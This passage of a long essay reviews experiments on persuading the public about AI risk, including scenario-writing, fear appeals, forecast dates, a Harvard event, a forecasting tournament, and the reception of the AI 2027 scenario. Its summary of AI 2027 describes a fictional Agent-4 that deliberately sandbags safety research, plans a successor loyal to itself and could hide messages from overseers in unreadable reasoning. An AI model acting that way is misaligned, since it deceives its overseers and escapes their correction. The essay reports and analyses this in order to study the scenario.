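A difference of 0.36 means about 64% of the people who wrote their own story felt closer to the problem than the average reader of the ready-made one did. This result was almost identical in the two experiments, but the effect on attitudes differed. People who had written about satellites wanted considerably more spending on satellite security, while those who had written about a delayed appointment hardly changed their views on science funding.

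"Closeness" here only partly overlaps with affective distance. The measure included whether participants agreed that they could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them. Someone who has just spent six minutes imagining this will probably agree, whether or not they feel anything. The ready-made story in the first experiment also had a different topic. It was about a girl whom doctors cured of cancer with a new therapy. Its readers may have felt less close to funding cuts because the story was about a scientific success, rather than because it was about someone else.

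Ashkinaze and colleagues think the results differed by topic because people already had firm opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the other topic in the previous two years, and political ideology predicted views on it much better. In the science funding experiment, people who knew little about the topic did change their attitudes (by 0.32 and 0.21), while the others barely changed theirs. AI is now constantly in the news, so readers of a story about AI in general may already have opinions as firm as those on science funding. A story about one unfamiliar danger, such as a model that copies itself to another computer, might be more persuasive.

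Participants' comments bear on how much detail a scenario should include. The 14-month wait helped some people picture the problem, but others found it unbelievable. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes changed more in that experiment. A scenario can evidently persuade many readers even when others find its details unbelievable.

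Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they forgot about policy. About one in eight complaints in the science experiment was of this kind. Similarly, a reader who imagines losing her job to the Halden machines may think hard about her mortgage without considering who should inspect the company.

### Fear and something to do about it

Health campaigners have argued for decades about whether frightening people helps. The communication researcher Kim Witte's influential Extended Parallel Process Model predicts that the effect depends on whether people think they can act effectively against the threat. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains that, under this model, people first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems large, they consider whether there is a response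 that works and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger; otherwise, they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message.

Researchers call the belief that a response works *response efficacy*, and the belief that one can carry it out *self-efficacy*. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) point out that a message can raise these beliefs, leave them out or undermine them. Quitting clearly works for a smoker, but she may doubt that she can do it. With AI, people often doubt the response instead. Anyone can sign a petition for a law, but many people doubt that a law would stop a determined company. Response efficacy is the *r* in the earlier calculation of whether a reader should support a policy.

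The theory offers another explanation for the results of the message tests, because parents can protect a child by taking away a chatbot but have no similarly simple way to protect humanity. Under the theory, some apparent complacency may also be fear control. A reader who stops following news about AI because it frightens her looks the same to an observer as one who never cared.

Health research supports the theory's claim about coping advice more firmly than its claim about fear. In Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, messages that combined strong fear with an effective response changed behaviour the most, while strong fear without an effective response produced the most defensiveness. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that even researchers who disagree about fear generally agree that telling people how to cope helps.

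But fear without a remedy doesn't seem to backfire on average. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people and found that frightening messages had a positive effect of roughly 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message described an effective response, but they found no conditions under which fear made these outcomes worse. Both reviews can be right, because a message may make some people look away while persuading a greater number.

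This is only moderately reassuring about AI, because most of the research deals with health, where people usually know of something they can do, such as quitting smoking, even if the leaflet doesn't mention it. Someone who reads that a superintelligent machine will kill everyone may not know of anything to do, and no AI experiment here varied whether the text suggested something. Ward's team did measure how controllable the risks seemed, but only to test whether including individual victims changed that perception.

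### Petitions that nobody counted

In the five AI and policy studies, people answered questions right after reading or writing something, and none of the studies reports a follow-up. Ashkinaze and colleagues name this as a limitation. It is therefore unclear whether a half-point rise would last for days or years.

These experiments provide even less evidence about action. Hoes and Gilardi list signing a petition for responsible AI among their outcomes but report no result for it in their main article. The satellite experiment asked whether people would vote against a politician who wanted to cut security funding. Those who had written their own story were 0.41 standard deviations more willing to do so than those who had read the ready-made one, but the experiment did not measure how they actually voted.

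This research comes closest to measuring behaviour with a chart of Google searches, which take at least a little effort. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. But journalists, students and lawyers also search for regulation when a lawsuit is in the news, and the researchers warn that such data are volatile.

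Research on fear in health messages goes back much further but has a similar gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared a frightening flipchart about tetanus with one that wasn't frightening, and found no difference in uptake.

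A better experiment on AI would give people either a frightening story or a mild one, with half the copies of each ending with a specific law that might help. Researchers would then offer everyone a real petition and contact them again a month later. If 10% of people signed after one version and 13% after another, the study would need about 1,800 people in each of the four groups, or more than 7,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that for their research on headlines.

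## Experiments with dates, arguments and debate

Much of what people read and hear about AI risk comes as expert forecasts of when a kind of AI will arrive, lists of reasons to worry, or debates, rather than as stories. Researchers have tested all three formats, on groups ranging from 22 specialists and forecasters to more than 11,000 members of the public.

### Near and distant events

Dates might matter because, according to construal level theory, people think of distant events in abstract terms and of near ones in concrete detail. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed the theory. *The Roles of Mental Construal Level Theory* gives the example of a conference. A year beforehand, a person may see it as a chance to learn about new research, but the day before she is thinking about ironing her trousers. *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged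 threats* describes a 1998 experiment in which Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing seven things either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined moving house next year were more likely to call it starting a new life than to mention packing boxes.

An event can also feel distant because it happens somewhere else, happens to other people, or is unlikely, as *The Long and Winding Road to Uncertainty* explains. The evidence for the theory is uneven. In *Association between abstraction level and time*, Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup (2023) timed people as they sorted words by pressing keys. People were faster when words about the present shared a key with concrete words and words about the future shared a key with abstract ones. This effect largely disappeared with words about the past. AI scenarios are about the future, where the results fit the theory better.

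A nurse who reads that a machine will do her job in 2060 may think about "the future of work", but if the date is next year, she may think about her rent. The theory is about how people picture an event, not how much they fear it, so the nearer date may not make her want the government to act, as campaigners might hope it would. A concrete picture can also be reassuring, because it may lead her to doubt that a machine could do tasks such as lifting patients.

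### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how forecast dates affected 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace people in many jobs, from software engineering to nursing. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

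According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups and found that reading any of the texts raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences. Readers also expected automation somewhat sooner, according to the university's press article, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In three earlier experiments by Zhang, which Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarises, warnings about automation also did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it.

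Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that it may have seemed more credible than the earlier dates. This would fit construal level theory, because an early date brings an event closer in time but can make it feel more distant by making it seem unlikely.

However, chance may explain why only one of the three dates differed significantly from the control group. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Even if every date raised worry by a tenth of a standard deviation, each comparison with the control group would then have had only roughly a 40% chance of reaching significance.

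Some evidence also suggests that Americans did not find early dates absurd. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reported survey results in which the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was only two years away. But people who expect very capable machines that soon can still expect their employers to take decades to buy them.

Americans' expectations about AI and jobs have changed slowly since 2024. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. A smaller share, 18%, thought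 in February 2026 that their job was likely to disappear within five years, according to *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement* (LatestLY, 2026).

Most people thus seem to expect AI to take jobs, but either other people's jobs or not until much later. A text that gives an earlier date does not address the belief that only other people will lose their jobs.

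### Wanting rules without being worried

Menon and Zhang's readers became more concerned without changing their views on policy, perhaps because people's support for rules doesn't depend much on how worried they are. *AI message testing August 2026*, a report by the consultancy Engagious (2026), notes that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can want rules against a danger they think unlikely, as most do with lift inspections. In the earlier calculation, even a small *p* justifies a law that is cheap and likely to work.

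A larger experiment did change what people wanted from politicians. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a pessimistic statement by an imaginary politician, who predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement or a balanced one, and a control group read nothing. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points.

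The statement may have worked because, unlike Menon and Zhang's texts, it proposed a remedy as well as describing a danger. But Battiston and colleagues also asked an easier question, since it is easier to agree that politicians should do something than to support a basic income. Their results on particular policies were less clear, and even the optimistic statement slightly increased support for redistribution.

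Battiston and colleagues also counted real signatures, which the experiments with stories and headlines did not. They offered everyone a choice of three petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they intended to sign one, but about 3% did, although the petition was a click away. Studies that measure only intentions therefore probably overstate action by a lot. No statement made people more willing to sign, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them less willing, by about three points.

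### Eleven short arguments

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested arguments instead of dates. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports its poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the largest. Each person estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the probability again.

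In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. The researchers then removed the counterarguments. In the large round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%.

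This is a very small effect. If the arguments had done nothing and people had changed their answers at random, a split as uneven as 100 to 75 would still occur about 6% of the time. The researchers call the poll "small and scrappy". How people entered their answers seems to have mattered at least as much as what they read. People who used a slider changed their answers more often than those who typed a number, perhaps because they couldn't set the slider to the same position again.

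One of the eleven texts was a decoy that claimed to be about a threat to humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Readers found it the third most compelling. The researchers took this as a bad sign for the public's ability to recognise a good argument. A commenter on the copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, suggested that readers rated the decoy highly because it is quite a good argument that AI will make music, and the researchers had asked only whether it was compelling.

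The least effective argument was an appeal to expert opinion, which told readers that experts put a substantial probability on extinction, such as 5%. But the median reader had started at 11%. Anyone who began above 5% and trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate, so readers may have responded sensibly to a badly chosen number. Engagious also had poor results with its first round of messages, which cited other people's warnings and failed to convince respondents that a catastrophe was plausible.

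The arguments that raised the public's estimates most were about people misusing powerful tools or losing control of ordinary human processes. Arguments about machines with bad goals of their own raised them less. The officials who checked *WarGames* similarly took the human intruder more seriously than the computer.

### An evening at Harvard

Reading a paragraph on a screen is a weak test of how much arguments can change people's minds. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

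Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely without interference. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, since 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

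| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

It makes sense that newcomers changed their minds most, because more of the arguments were new to them. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might have realised how little they had known, and reported less earlier familiarity than they would have an hour before. This would produce some of the same pattern. The ten "experts" also rated their own familiarity, and only two of them changed their estimates.

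The audience was far from typical, since people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Of those in the comparison, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When other researchers asked AI specialists a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 5%. There was no control group, and Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk. People who have just applauded a speaker may also not want to contradict him, even anonymously.

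Even so, the newcomers' change of 12 points is about nine times the average change in the AI Impacts poll. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments too, and most of those who changed their estimates raised them. The difference may be that Soares was there to answer. In the poll no one answered the counterarguments, and one reader of the AI Impacts post suggested following each of them with a reply. A written scenario is more like the poll, because its author can't respond when a reader thinks of an objection.

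### Eight weeks of disagreement

If an hour of discussion can change newcomers' minds, several weeks might bring experienced people closer to agreement. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group consisted of 11 specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. For eight weeks both groups read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

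At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. In odds, the gap shrank from about 330-fold to about 210-fold. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave a reason unrelated to the debate, which was that politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

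Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. They also largely agreed about the next few years. They looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could survive on their own and avoid being switched off. Yet the institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average.

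An informative question can change a person's estimate so little on average because the estimate should already take account of the possible answers. In the institute's illustration, someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). She might become much less worried, but most likely she will become slightly more worried.

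The groups agreed much more about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Such a sceptic could accept almost everything in the Halden scenario except the dates. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

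All these numbers reflect opinion in the spring of 2023. AI has improved quickly since then, and Kestin and Soares point out that it became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than ten years earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021. Sceptics who based their doubts on slow progress now have less reason for them. But faster progress does not settle their other doubts, such as whether AI systems will often develop goals that lead to extinction, or whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very capable machine.

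### Calm warnings and open panic

Participants in these studies mostly heard about catastrophe in a calm tone. On 11 November 2026, a day after the group behind *AI 2027* shortened its forecasts, two writers published essays relevant to whether a calm tone is a mistake.

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) accepts that AI safety researchers are sincere but argues that their tone makes it hard to convince others of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", which to Wennerberg sounds like "a fun little factoid". Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, had put a 20% chance on AI ending normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or the surrounding chaos. Wennerberg thinks he buried this in dry qualifiers. He argues that most people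 who believed such a thing would be frantic, and that nobody doubts the sincerity of protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates. He also suspects that the researchers enjoy the idea of the apocalypse a little, as Harris suspected of his audience.

Polls give this only limited support. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of 2,064 adults thought AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, while 26% called the warnings marketing. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These questions were about company leaders rather than researchers like Shlegeris, but many people evidently worry about the danger without trusting the people who warn of it.

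Wennerberg's claim that believers would be frantic also fits the public badly. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of American voters think AI is likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% name it as one of their two most important issues. These voters are at least as calm as Hubinger. They may be complacent, think politicians can't do anything about it, or not quite mean what they told the pollster. One reader of the AI Impacts post doubted that the typical person really expects a one-in-nine chance of extinction, because the world would look different if people did.

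Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, wants people to be openly alarmed because he thinks the evidence justifies it. He contrasts critics who have been wrong about AI for ten years with people who sounded mad and turned out to be right, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own. Bregman also cites evaluators at METR, who found that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before.

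This is a good reason to take Kokotajlo's forecasts of AI's abilities seriously, but it lends less support to a forecast of catastrophe, which depends on the machines' goals and how people respond. Bregman also gives little weight to the superforecasters, who had excellent records and put the risk at 0.12%. His appeal to experts may have trouble persuading readers, since such appeals did poorly in both the AI Impacts poll and the Engagious test. But those messages gave readers little reason to trust the experts, while Bregman points to a track record.

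None of these experiments compared calm and frightened versions of the same warning. Hou and colleagues' packet of warnings was mostly sober, yet it changed readers' views more than the headlines about extinction did, so a sober tone doesn't prevent persuasion. Health research suggests that frightening messages also work, especially when they include advice on what to do. The audience matters too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Tone is unlikely to explain that difference unless the two groups were hearing different people.

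Tone may also matter less than conduct. If a surgeon calmly tells a patient that an operation carries a 20% risk of death, he doesn't conclude that she is lying, but he might if she then acted as if the risk didn't matter. Wennerberg's sharpest remark about Hubinger is about his job rather than his exclamation mark, because Hubinger responded to the danger by going to work for a company that builds the technology. The protesters gave up their homes and risked prison, which makes their placards much more convincing.

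Shlegeris's dry sentence has one advantage over a placard that reads "AI WILL KILL US ALL". It includes a probability and a deadline, so people can score it in November 2027. His Brier score will be 0.04 if life is still normal then and 0.64 if it isn't.

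## AI 2027 and its readers

Shlegeris's sentence contains one prediction that people can score. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published as a website in April 2025, contains dozens. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, where, according to The Star, he wrote internal reports on how a race to human-level AI might unfold. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. His four co-authors include Eli Lifland, who has the best record in RAND's forecasting competition, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger who rewrote the group's material in a livelier style.

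### What a visitor finds

The story consists of dated entries that begin in mid-2025. Beside them, a panel of statistics changes as the reader scrolls. When the story reaches late 2026, the panel shows a leading AI company with $35 billion in annual revenue that needs six gigawatts of power. The story has about a hundred footnotes, as well as boxes that readers can open for technical explanations.

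AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose main rival is a fictional Chinese one called DeepCent. In early 2026 OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 to improve its methods 50% faster than it could without AI. Chinese spies steal the next model, Agent-2, in February 2027. A month later Agent-3 can write code better than any human, and by September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each a better AI researcher than any person.

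Because Agent-4's training rewarded success much more than honesty, it wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects. It deliberately does poor work on any research that might expose it, and it plans a successor that will be loyal to itself. Its overseers find a clue when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some safety research, which makes sense if the noise is disrupting an effort to fail. A whistleblower leaks this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

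In October 2027, the story splits into two endings, "race" and "slowdown", and the reader chooses which to follow. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the possible outcomes are human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, so even the hopeful ending is fairly grim.

### Which abilities come with an argument

Most novelists stipulate their machines and move on. Kokotajlo and colleagues published supplements that argue for several of theirs.

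| Stipulated capability | Date in the story | Where the authors argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human programmer in AI research, but is faster and cheap to copy | March 2027 | Timelines supplement |
| Reasoning in a form that people can't read | March 2027 | A box in the story |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same, for all the mental work of AI research | August 2027 | Takeoff supplement |
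| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | Takeoff supplement |
| Artificial superintelligence: much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 | Takeoff supplement |

The case for the coder starts from measurements by METR, which times skilled people on tasks and tests AI systems on the same tasks. The length of programming tasks AI could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting faster, AI would manage tasks that take people years by March 2027.

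Peter Johnson, a reader who examined the model behind this forecast, objected that it assumed such strong acceleration that the starting point hardly mattered, and that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to human-level AI within a few years. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, admitted in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that it had built this part quickly and roughly, but said that its views depended more on a second method, which estimates the gaps between test tasks and real programming.

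The takeoff supplement makes a bolder claim about what happens after the coder arrives. It estimates that humans alone would need about a hundred years to get from there to superintelligence, and that AI would shorten this to about one. The critic Steve Newman replied with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much the slow parts of a process limit the whole. If 1% of the work can't go any faster, the whole can never go more than a hundred times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Newman put the necessary speed-up at 250-fold, which would be possible only if no more than 0.4% of the work stayed slow.

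Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that if a machine beats the best humans at every research task, humans no longer slow any part of the research. This is true by definition if such a machine exists, so the argument is then about computing power. Experiments need chips, and adding researchers doesn't increase the number of chips. Greenblatt thinks that much better judgement about which experiments to run might make the same chips a hundred times more useful, but he accepts that this is the important question.

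Agent-4's motives also have a supplement, although the authors say that there is no consensus about what goals such systems would develop.

### How a scenario forecast differs from a story

For Kokotajlo, the difference lies in what the writer is trying to get right. At the workshop he recalled, some people invented a character and imagined her day. He and his co-authors instead wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period that would follow from it, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it all again. They say they were aiming for "predictive accuracy" rather than any particular ending.

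AI 2027 has two endings, written for different purposes. The race ending came first and describes what seemed most plausible to the authors. They also wanted a more hopeful ending, so they wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. It is a forecast of how things would go well if they did. Because both endings branch from the same point in the story, a reader could easily take them for equally likely.

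Some readers found parts of the plot implausible. Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, asked why Agent-4 would let people restrict it when it handled the company's cybersecurity and could presumably see them discussing the evidence. Kokotajlo said he had thought of this and decided not to change the story. Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at corporate politics, or the committee might have met where it couldn't listen. Either explanation would satisfy most readers of a thriller, but a forecast becomes a little less probable with each such explanation it needs.

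### Detail, imagination and probability

In the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work out specific possibilities even when any one of them is unlikely.

The cost of detail is easy to calculate. Suppose a reader picks out five steps in the story:

1. OpenBrain automates programming.
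2. This speeds up its research enormously.
3. The resulting system has goals that nobody intended.
4. The staff can't prove it.
5. The company keeps using the system.

A reader of AI 2027 might split its scenario into five steps and give each an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened. She should then give the whole sequence only a 33% chance (0.8^5), even though she seems to agree with the scenario. If she counts ten such steps, she should give it 11%.

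Readers seldom multiply the probabilities of a scenario's events, and added detail can make the whole scenario seem more likely when it should seem less. People who judge a combination of events more likely than one of its parts commit the *conjunction fallacy*, as in the Linda puzzle. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters in 1982. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although relations are suspended whenever both events happen. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension, while the first group had to think of one themselves. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 similarly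 gives the White House a reason to put military staff inside OpenBrain.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Afterwards, they gave the candidate they had imagined winning a better chance. But the effect can reverse if the event is hard to picture. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students thought they were more likely to catch it if they had imagined familiar symptoms such as headaches, and less likely if they had struggled to imagine an inflamed liver.

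If *AI 2027* has similar effects, readers may overestimate the parts they can picture, such as the spies, and underestimate the unreadable reasoning, called "neuralese" in the scenario. Current language models reason mostly in words, and each word or fragment carries only about 17 bits of information. A model that fed its own internal numbers back to itself could pass on perhaps a thousand times more, in a form its overseers couldn't read. Neuralese matters more to the plot than the spies' theft does, but it is harder to dramatize.

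The usual reply to multiplying the probabilities of the steps is that the same outcome may come about in other ways. AI 2027 makes this point about neuralese: if it never becomes practical, AI systems might instead learn an efficient artificial language or learn to hide messages in innocent-looking English. Suppose the five-step story has a 33% chance of happening, and if any step fails there is still a 30% chance of reaching the same outcome another way. The outcome then has a 53% chance (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.3). For the ten-step story, the chance of the outcome is about 38%, more than three times the chance of the story itself.

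This reply is correct, but its strength depends on the 30% figure being accurate. The other routes may all depend on the same thing. For example, if AI research stalls because the experiments need too many chips, the language the machines would have thought in won't matter. AI 2027 also concedes that its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AI systems still reasoned in mostly honest English when they began to automate research.

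### Forecast, fiction, pitch or warning

Some sceptics took *AI 2027* as a forecast and bet against it. Diego Basch bet the authors $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo had written in 2021. Kulveit will pay $800 if he loses and collect $100 if he wins, so the bet makes sense only if he is at least 89% sure. The AI Futures Project called the terms a gift to him in its post.

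Readers who took *AI 2027* as fiction had several complaints. Emily (2025), in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, explains why the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 uses the term "fan fiction". Writers of fan fiction don't need to build a world, because their readers already know it. She thinks *AI 2027* relies in the same way on a world laid out by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, yet passes itself off as original and factual. Her objection is strongest for Agent-4's motives, which may seem arbitrary to readers who have never heard why a machine might want influence. But *AI 2027* does argue for those motives, and it gives dates by which it can turn out to be wrong, which fan fiction rarely does.

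Kokotajlo and colleagues expected this reaction. In their entry for May 2027, most people still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because "it sounds like science fiction". This prediction may be right about officials, but it also puts sceptical readers in an awkward position, because their doubts resemble a mistake that people make in the story.

Other critics called the text a funding pitch for OpenAI. In it, OpenBrain stays ahead of all its rivals, earns enormous revenue and has the president's support, which is what investors would like to hear from a company that loses billions of dollars a year. These critics don't necessarily think that Kokotajlo meant to help OpenAI, but they suspect that he still held its picture of the future when he left. However, he had been prepared to give up his shares rather than promise not to criticise the company, and the text includes an ending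 in which the AI wipes out humanity, which would be unusual in a funding pitch. Even so, a text can attract money that its authors never wanted, as Marcus feared.

Readers can also take *AI 2027* mainly as a warning about China. Whenever a character wants to stop using Agent-4, another points out that DeepCent will catch up. *AI 2027* presents the race as a danger in itself, because it leaves people no time to check their AI systems. But a reader can believe every event in the story and still conclude that the United States should go faster.

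### Readership, attention and policy

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks. Some no doubt left after a paragraph, so the number of readers is unknown. The authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI and appeared on many podcasts. Somebody put a dancing anime girl in front of their statistics panel, and a bar in San Francisco showed the result at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour".

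The most important known reader is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo, introducing the conversation by asking when Skynet would be fully operational (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Later that month Douthat interviewed Vance, who told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, though not on the scale of "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance said he didn't know. He added that if China didn't pause too, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

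People who worry about AI disagreed about whether this was good news. In *AI #117*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz called Vance's reading a surprise "in a good way". One commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the scenario had failed completely if it left Vance thinking of a pause as a gift to China. Another thought it was a great success that a vice president hadn't immediately dismissed the idea.

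Vance's remarks are weak evidence for either conclusion. American officials had talked about beating China in new technologies for a decade, so he might have given the same answer without reading the scenario. He took the question of a pause seriously, but Douthat raised it, and nobody had recorded Vance's view before he read the scenario. The remarks do show that a text by five people outside government had reached the vice president within two months, and that he thought it respectable enough to mention.

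Vance has since expressed other worries about AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he is uneasy about people treating AI as a person, and contrasts this with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. According to a summary of The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026), it isn't clear how his views might become policy. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. None of this connects *AI 2027* to a particular law or order, and the case for its influence on policy is weaker than the case for *WarGames*.

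*AI 2027* didn't predict that the public would become very alarmed. It forecast that in 2027, even with AI systems able to hack on their own, only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's poll. It argued that the most frightening abilities would stay secret and that the poll is hard to move. In the story, though, the figure reaches 20% in October 2027, after the leak to the *New York Times*.

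### The dates move back

During 2025 the authors moved their forecasts later. Marcus and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, treated the change as discrediting. To judge whether they were right, readers need to know which date the authors had given.

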